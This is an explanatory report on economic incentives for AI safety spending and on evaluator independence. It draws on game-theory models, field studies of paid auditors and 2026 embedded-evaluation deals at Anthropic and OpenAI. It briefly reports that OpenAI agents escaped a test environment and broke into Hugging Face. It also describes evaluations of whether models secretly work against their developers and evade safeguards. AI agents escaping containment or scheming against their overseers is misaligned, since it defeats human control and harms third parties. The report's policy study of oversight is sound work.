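Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, the deployers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, such as collecting unsafe answers and training the model to avoid them. Each deployer then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides how much to spend on further safety training, and chooses how much to produce.

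In the baseline, deployers bear all the accident costs. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies, whose reputations would suffer if their chatbots offered unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each additional example helps less than the one before. The provider's data benefits every deployer, but it suits each deployer's work less well than data that deployer has collected itself.

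Each deployer has a target level of safety, at which the last dollar spent on safety saves exactly one dollar, and adds whatever safety work the provider's contribution leaves undone. If the target is 100 units and the provider's work is worth 30 units to each deployer, each adds 70. If the provider raises its contribution to 60, each adds only 40. The product is no safer, but four deployers together avoid 120 units of repeated work. More spending by the provider makes the product safer only once its contribution exceeds 100 units.

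In this case, free-riding by the deployers does not add to the risk and may even be efficient, because it lowers the cost of oversight.

#### Why weak regulation does not backfire here

Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and to their game not explicitly modelling competition and bargaining. Deployers also respond differently in the two models when the developer withdraws from safety work. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds a fixed amount of safety, so the product becomes less safe if the developer withdraws. A duty forces the deployer to fill the gap, which makes withdrawal profitable for the developer. Tsoy's deployers fill the gap even without a duty because they bear the cost of accidents, so a duty below their target gives the provider no new opportunity to profit by withdrawing.

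The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies agree on the split before anyone invests, so a developer that cuts its effort keeps its percentage. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fees after investment, when a less safe AI model is worth less to its customers.

A minimum duty on the provider doesn't reduce safety in Tsoy's analysis, but a weak one may not increase it. For example, if the duty requires the provider to raise its contribution from 30 to 60 units, each deployer cuts its own from 70 to 40, and the total stays at 100. A duty on the deployers has an effect only if it exceeds their target. If either duty is too strict, the deployers may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

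#### Fees and competition

The provider receives only part of the value that its safety work creates, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The size of the shortfall depends on how the provider charges. Tsoy compares fees per token, the unit of text by which providers measure use, with subscriptions, in which a deployer pays a fixed sum plus the cost of running the model. A fee per token makes each additional sale more expensive for the deployer, so the deployer produces less and uses the model less. The fixed part of a subscription doesn't affect how much the deployer produces.

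For example, suppose there are four deployers whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). Each dollar that the provider collects in token fees costs a deployer about $1.36, because the deployer's higher unit costs also lose it sales to rivals. If the provider and the deployers have equal bargaining power, the provider receives 50 cents of every dollar of benefit under a subscription but only about 37 cents under token fees, so it invests more in safety under a subscription. Total safety rises only if this takes the provider's contribution above the deployers' target, since otherwise the deployers reduce their own contributions by as much as the provider adds.

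Competition leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can gain customers at its rivals' expense. But competition also reduces each deployer's profit, which lowers its safety target. Adding deployers to a small market can therefore reduce total safety. In a large enough market, adding deployers increases total safety, because the provider's safety work benefits so many of them that it is worth exceeding their target.

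#### Making the provider liable

Tsoy also considers token fees when the provider is liable for accidents. Suppose a deployer pays $20 million in fees and expects $10 million in accident costs. If the law shifts $4 million of those costs to the provider, the fees rise to $24 million. The deployer still expects to pay $30 million in total, and the extra $4 million in fees covers the provider's new liability. Both companies' profits and safety spending stay the same.

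This result applies when the law divides existing accident costs differently. If the law adds new costs, such as an additional fine on the provider, the companies have more to gain from avoiding accidents, but the model is less profitable, so they have less reason to invest in it. Safety spending rises if more training can prevent most of the new costs and may fall if it can't.

In this version, the provider and each deployer negotiate the fee and the deployer's safety spending together, so the provider can insist on a certain level of care. If the provider couldn't check whether the deployer kept to the agreement, shifting liability to the provider could create moral hazard, because the deployer would save money by being careless while the provider paid for part of the damage.

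### A repair that buyers cannot verify

In Tsoy's model, deployers know how much the provider has spent on safety before they agree on a fee. Real deployers may have to rely on what the provider tells them. Suppose a provider could repair a fault for $3 million, which would spare each of four deployers $4 million in accidents and workarounds. If the deployers can verify the repair, the provider can charge each of them an extra $1 million. The provider then makes $1 million in profit, and each deployer is $3 million better off.

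If the deployers can't verify the repair, the developer could charge them the extra $4 million in total and keep it all instead of making the repair. The deployers expect this and refuse to pay. The developer then has no reason to make the repair, and the deployers bear $16 million in avoidable costs. This can happen even if everyone knows that the fault exists.

An imperfect evaluator could solve this problem. Suppose it approves every genuine repair and half of all fake ones, and the deployers pay extra only for an approved model. A developer that fakes the repair then collects the extra payment half the time, so a genuine repair is more profitable if the deployers pay more than $6 million extra in total, or $1.5 million each. If the evaluator approved fewer fakes, a smaller payment would be enough. If it approved more than about 81% of them, even the full $16 million would be too little.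 These figures leave out the evaluator's fee, which the savings would also have to cover.

Even when everyone can verify a repair, the developer may not make it, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the repair costs $7 million. With the bargaining shares from the earlier example, the developer receives $8 million of the $16 million benefit under a subscription and makes the repair, but under token fees it receives about $5.9 million and doesn't. If the repair cost $10 million, the developer wouldn't make it under either arrangement, even though it would save the deployers $6 million more than it cost.

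Liability also matters more when buyers can't verify safety. If the developer had to cover a fifth of the deployers' losses, skipping the $3 million repair would cost it $3.2 million. It would make the repair even if nobody could check, provided the deployers could trace their losses to the fault and recover that share. Even if the developer had already included its expected liability in the price, it would save money by making the repair. So Tsoy's finding that it doesn't matter who bears existing accident costs depends on the companies being able to observe each other's safety work.

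### A simulated market with an evaluator

The games above have no separate evaluator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a computer simulation of an AI market. Six model providers compete for 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds, and each divides its budget among research, safety and product work. The simulation also includes a regulator, news media and four kinds of funder. No participant can see a model's true capabilities, but the evaluator publishes benchmark scores, which influence consumers' choices and funders' investments.

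Dave and colleagues run the simulation in two ways. In one, fixed rules determine what the providers, funders and regulator do. In the other, language models take the roles of company strategy teams, investment committees and regulatory staff, and make these decisions after reading descriptions of the market. Consumers and the media follow fixed rules in both.

In one of their cases, Dave and colleagues consider an evaluator that sells services to the providers it evaluates. Providers pay for each submission from their research budgets, can submit several times and publish only the best result, and can buy early access. Dave and colleagues want to know whether this directs investment towards the providers that submit most aggressively and harms consumers as a result.

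Suppose a model's true score is 70, but each result has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A provider that submits the model once gets 70 on average, while one that submits it ten times and publishes the best result gets about 73. If funders mistake the difference for quality, the second provider receives more money and can afford more submissions, even if the evaluator falsifies no results.

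Dave and colleagues describe their test of this case as a small-sample comparison. In the test, the effect on market concentration, the extent to which a few providers dominate the market, was in opposite directions depending on whether fixed rules or language models made the decisions. The paper's larger sets of runs, 50 with rules and 10 with language models per condition, come from a different study, on keeping benchmark questions secret.

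The opposite signs could be due to chance, given the small sample. They could also mean that the effect depends on how companies make decisions. Nobody has shown that either the rules or the language models behave like real AI companies. Either way, the comparison doesn't show whether an evaluator that sells services to providers makes a market more concentrated. It does suggest checking real data to see whether providers that make more paid submissions attract more investment than their users' satisfaction would justify.

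A result can be wrong even when the two methods agree. In the study of secret questions, the rules and the language models agreed on the direction of the effect for 12 of 13 benchmarks. But both versions calculate scores in the same way, so Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement doesn't test the scoring. They also chose the skills that each benchmark rewards and based consumer satisfaction on their own estimates of what users need. They say the simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, not to predict any real market.

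The results on secret questions are still a useful warning for evaluators. In the language-model runs, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. One was a test of clinical reasoning that mainly measured medical knowledge. The secret version gave more weight to general reasoning, at which the simulated providers were better, so their scores rose although the models were no more useful to clinicians. Keeping questions secret can prevent providers from training for a test, but a hospital would still need to know whether the test measures the right skills.

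### How the assumptions differ

| Source | Who can observe safety | Who bears accident costs | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Both companies and the regulator | Nobody separately; safer products earn more revenue | One developer; deployers don't compete |
| Tsoy | The provider and the deployers | Deployers, or both in the version with liability | One provider; deployers compete |
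| The $3 million repair | Only the developer, unless an evaluator checks | Deployers | One developer; no competition among deployers |
| Dave and colleagues | Nobody directly; consumers rely on scores and experience | Providers, through lost customers and regulatory action | Six providers compete; one evaluator |

Laufer and colleagues' warning about weak duties applies best where a deployer would not voluntarily make up for a developer's neglect, perhaps because accidents do the deployer little harm or because it doesn't know what the developer has left undone. Tsoy's more optimistic result fits a deployer that suffers from its own product's failures and can detect them. A travel agency, for example, might see complaints about a chatbot within days. A hospital, by contrast, may never learn that a wrong dose came from the model, and it would then have no reason to spend more on checks.

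The effect of competition among providers also depends on what buyers can see. Tsoy argues that the threat of losing a customer to another provider would lower fees but leave safety spending unchanged, if switching takes some effort. The argument assumes that buyers can compare the providers' safety. If they can compare only prices and benchmark scores, a provider that cuts safety spending can offer a lower price without appearing worse.

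Tsoy, like Laufer and colleagues, assumes that regulators enforce safety standards perfectly, which leaves out the difficulty of checking whether a company complies. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and studies errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. An accident that mostly harms people who neither sell nor buy the model may cost the developer and deployer very little. The two companies could then observe each other's work perfectly, agree on a fee that suits both, and still spend too little on safety.

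## Field studies of paid inspectors in other industries

Field studies in other industries have examined how inspectors behave when the company they inspect also pays them, a question simulations can't settle. Researchers repeated the inspectors' measurements, or compared their verdicts before and after a change in who paid. The most informative study is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India.

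### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant in the trial normally hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

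*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards in the rules. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. It also punished polluters by cutting off their water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the trial.

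Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken. In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) noted that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business to focus on consulting. Careful auditors had higher costs than careless ones, and few plants wanted careful audits.

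#### The reform

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four elements, most of which they expected to work poorly alone.

| Element | Old system | New system | Weakness if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
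| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random | A low fee could still lead auditors to skip measurements |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees | Auditors could pocket the extra money or pass it back to the plant |
| Backchecks | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced | A reputation for leniency would still win business |
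| Accuracy bonus (second year) | None | Pay varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees | Nobody could measure accuracy without backchecks |

The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points and in the same way, typically ten days later. They never audited plants of this type, so they had no clients among the plants to protect. In the second year, pay still averaged 45,000 rupees per audit, but the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

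#### Effects on the auditors' reports

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, the auditors reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. If the plants had been doing just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have bunched there.

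Across all pollutants, the colleges found that about 56% of readings at plants under the old system were within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85%. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

Auditors' pollution readings under the old system were also too low, by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the reform removed nearly 70% of that error. For one common measure of waste in water, even 0.13 standard deviations was almost 90% of the legal limit. Some false reporting continued after the reform, although the 2012 draft had described the bias as essentially eliminated. At plants under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

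To check whether better auditors had simply chosen to work under the new system, Duflo and colleagues compared firms with themselves, using the 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year that worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the colleges' readings, puts the improvement at 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error includes zero.

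#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

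The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. A very dirty plant therefore had much more to lose from an honest audit than one slightly over the limit. The average effect also depends on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

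More accurate audits reduced a hidden risk, but plants cleaned up mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results. An honest evaluation of an AI model may also change little if the developer faces no consequences when its model does badly.

The reform also did nothing to make plants submit to an audit. About 30% filed no report in a given year under either system, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system these included especially dirty plants. AI companies could avoid scrutiny in the same way if they can decline an outside test.

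#### Why the trial tests the package

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of who pays. Testing every combination of the four elements would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give clear answers.

There is some indirect evidence about two elements of the new system. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their plants. No comparable evidence exists for paying auditors from a central fund. The trial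 is therefore strong evidence against having plants pay their own auditors with weak checks, and for the particular system that replaced this arrangement, but it doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough on its own.

The new system was more expensive to run because the average fee nearly doubled and the colleges also had to be paid. Duflo and colleagues estimate the added costs at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. In the terms used for AI, the reform raised oversight cost and reduced hidden risk.

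Duflo and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors, and that the effects could fade if, for example, the colleges began to collude with the auditors. But J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded, considers it reasonable to assume in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that adapted versions of the reform would produce similar results elsewhere. No later trial seems to have tested this in another industry, so it is safer for now not to assume that the findings apply elsewhere.

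### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began to charge the issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference in timing to compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds between 1971 and 1978.

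While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. A general improvement in companies' finances would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain why S&P caught up. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain. In a summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

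The study shows that S&P became more generous, but not that it became less accurate, since its earlier ratings might have been too harsh. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) that investors get a stronger and less biased signal when issuers pay for ratings than under the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage products at the centre of the 2008–2009 financial crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. But this evidence only supports the order of the ratings. If an agency raised every rating by one grade, the order would stay the same and investors would underestimate their losses.

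Charging investors for ratings doesn't remove every reason for leniency either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating helps them too. An agency's owners may also influence its ratings. Two shareholders together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010, and *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's was more favourable than S&P to companies in which those shareholders had important investments.

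A hospital that needs a certificate before it can use an AI model might want an easy test as much as the developer does. Having deployers rather than developers pay for the test would therefore help only if the deployers wanted to know about the model's faults.

### Competition among vehicle testers

In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 facilities. It found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, had an effect, though a smaller one than the last. New garages were especially likely to respond to competition with leniency, while garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less.

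By passing a car that pollutes too much, a garage can earn more than the test fee, because the customer may come back for repairs and servicing for years. An AI evaluator that also sells consulting to developers would have a similar reason to be lenient.

Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors at random, and cars in busy areas might be cleaner. They consider this very unlikely to explain the results, partly because competition increased leniency significantly more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. For cars built before 1996, garages measure the exhaust, and a dishonest mechanic can test a cleaner car instead. Newer cars have an onboard computer that records faults, which makes cheating harder.

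New York's garages appear to have competed on leniency rather than on the quality of their tests, because a driver gains nothing from learning that the car should fail. AI evaluators might compete on quality if developers' customers valued a strict evaluator's approval. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

Governments can also outsource testing without creating this competition, or do the testing themselves. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 US states that licensed many private testing firms, one that licensed a single private company and 11 that ran their own stations.

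### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The opposite problem is an examiner who is too close to the builder. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve new aircraft designs, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays these employees and manages their careers.

Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

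The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the approval process and published its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not give the test result to the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of the employees who did the FAA's checking at Boeing, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

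In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA's staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

The simulator result pointed to a hidden risk. The people checking from inside Boeing were close to the information, but that didn't ensure it reached the FAA. An outside inspector without access to Boeing's simulator records might never have found the result, though. We also can't learn from accident investigations how often delegation fails.

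### Public and private auditors

Industries divide the work of auditing in very different ways. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They split each audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

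Public bodies did more of the inspection where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies and the companies' own staff collect the evidence, but public bodies judge it. Radio devices are numerous, varied and comparatively harmless, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the public body supervises them.

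Stein and colleagues use this pattern to suggest a division of labour for AI:

| Type of AI audit | Suggested auditor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings | Public bodies, or experts they appoint | Severe potential harm and sensitive information |
| Tests through an ordinary user interface | Private evaluators under public supervision | Less sensitive information and more standardised methods |
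| Audits of company governance and security | Private auditors under public supervision | Established practice in other industries |

They would let the audited company choose its auditor only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised. They also estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of audit staff.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison describes who does the work, not how well the arrangements perform. With only nine cases, history and politics could account for much of the pattern. A regulator may also examine less for itself than its formal responsibility suggests. Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as heavily involved in all three stages in aviation, yet Boeing's employees did much of the checking for the 737 MAX.

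### Applying the Gujarat reform to AI

The colleges in Gujarat could take a second water sample at the same outlet and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI tests are even easier to repeat, because a factory's waste water changes from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and another evaluator can give it the same questions under the same settings. If an evaluator misreported ten results and a public body repeated a random 20% of its tests, there would be about a 90% chance that the repeated tests included at least one of the ten.

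Repeating a test is less useful when nobody agrees on what counts as a pass. Stein and colleagues say that tests in which experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave are unstandardised and demand a lot of skill, time and money. If one team finds a dangerous fault this way, another can usually try to reproduce it. But if the first team reports finding nothing and a second team finds nothing either, that doesn't show that the first looked hard. Planting faults could help check how hard a team looked, but only for the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

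An accuracy bonus for AI testers would have the same limits. In Gujarat, the researchers could pay auditors according to how close their pollution readings were to a second set of readings. But a bonus for matching a second team's findings about an AI system might reward both teams for running the obvious tests and leaving out the unusual ones.

The small number of AI evaluators is another problem. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat trial. If only two organisations can test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, random assignment would still pair a developer with each of them about half the time, giving it plenty of opportunity to build a relationship with both. A regulator might also hesitate to strike off a dishonest evaluator, because doing so would remove half the available capacity.

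Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, but add that in recent US history even very concentrated markets have failed without regulatory oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a new client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments may suit AI, since an evaluator who already knows a developer's systems can spend more of a short assessment on testing, but they also give the developer more time to win the evaluator over.

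There are too few leading AI developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat, which couldn't separate the effects of its four elements even with 473 plants. Researchers could randomise individual tests instead. For example, they could tell evaluators that a public body would repeat some types of test but not others, and see whether the reported results differed. This would measure how backchecks affect evaluators' reports, but not whether developers then made their models safer.

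## What contracts, funding and laws show about evaluators' independence

In Gujarat, researchers could check auditors' reports against a second reading from the same chimney. The public evidence on AI evaluators is mostly contracts, company announcements, evaluators' disclosures and laws. These documents show who can hire, pay or restrict an evaluator, but they don't prove that the evaluator's tests work.

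Most of the terms date from autumn 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September and added METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

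Two documents propose standards for judging these arrangements. A public letter of September 2026 sets out the minimum conditions of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. Under these conditions, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, AI companies should not own or govern their embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Reuters reported in October that more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, and that it also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal led by the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a formal route for raising serious concerns.

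### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this is a concern. A developer could pick the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, even if it neither owns nor governs that evaluator.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they can take a job with a developer they have assessed. Nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing have similar rules. But with rotation, each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and there may not be enough evaluators. According to the proposal, excluding everyone with past ties to a leading developer is also impractical, because so few people have the necessary expertise.

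Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would keep out unqualified firms, but Fathom describes its plan as a marketplace, so developers would presumably still choose among the licensed firms. Auditors in Gujarat also needed regular recertification, but they still reported false readings for the plants that hired them.

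### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the embedded evaluation work at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models, try to make them misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and check their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to follow models through training and speak directly to employees, but that many details are still undecided.

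Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". In its letter, the Forum objects only to pay that depends on the findings, so a fixed fee would be acceptable. But even with a fixed fee, an evaluator's hope of a renewed contract can depend on its findings, and no clause about fees can remove that incentive.

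In the announcement, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That figure is a forecast of each company's investment, not a fee for Accenture. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in independent evaluation, whereas Accenture's press release describes it as investment in AI safety, which could include much else. For Accenture, an average of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small evaluator might not be.

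The more serious conflict comes from the companies' other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude models, according to TechInformed. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic described a joint product to help companies' technology chiefs adopt Claude Code across their engineering departments. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the evaluators' letter argues against this kind of tie, so the arrangement seems unlikely to meet the letter's condition.

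Anthropic presents Accenture's work with business customers as an advantage because Accenture sees how companies use AI in practice. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, so it depends on Claude less than the joint group might suggest. Accenture could sell a client a rival model if Claude did badly, but it would still have an interest in clients buying AI from some company.

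A strict division between Faculty and the rest of Accenture would help, but the press release names Marc Warner as both chief executive of Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture, so at least one senior person would work on both sides. Warner told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic has said that it will also use other evaluators and that Accenture will work for other developers. A second evaluator without Accenture's commercial ties could check Accenture's findings.

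### METR's refusal of payment

METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, so it has no fee to lose if a developer dislikes a report. It told CNBC that OpenAI paid it nothing for investigating the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024.

Even with no money at stake, METR could still lose its free access to developers' models, and the Hugging Face report shows how such dependence can influence what an evaluator writes. METR and its partner Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. According to Reuters, they said their choices in drafting, editing and redacting reflected a worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. They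 stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still face questions about personal ties. AFP reported that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as accounting firms must. Disclosure would let readers take these ties into account, but wouldn't remove them.

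#### Evaluators' funds and developers' resources

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars, according to CNBC. METR's $71 million is only 0.7% of even $10 billion. Two METR employees and a contractor worked on the Hugging Face report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

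Commercial evaluators can grow faster. Vals AI, a start-up that builds industry-specific tests of AI models, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Accenture's expected $200 million a year is nearly three times METR's total new commitments. The evaluator with the most money currently also has the closest business ties to the developer, though one example doesn't show that this must be so.

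Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor considering an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Pooled funding could reduce that risk. Suppose five developers each paid $40 million a year into a common fund that hired the evaluators. The fund would receive $200 million a year, as much as Accenture expects to invest annually, and a developer that left over an unfavourable report would take away only a fifth of it. If the law required the payments, no developer could leave. The developers could still act together to weaken the evaluators unless someone else ran the fund.

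### What evaluators may see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models act as intended. A developer that refused a further request would have to explain why.

Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

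OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In its statement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for each organisation:

| Evaluator | Subject | Limits |
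|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
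| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

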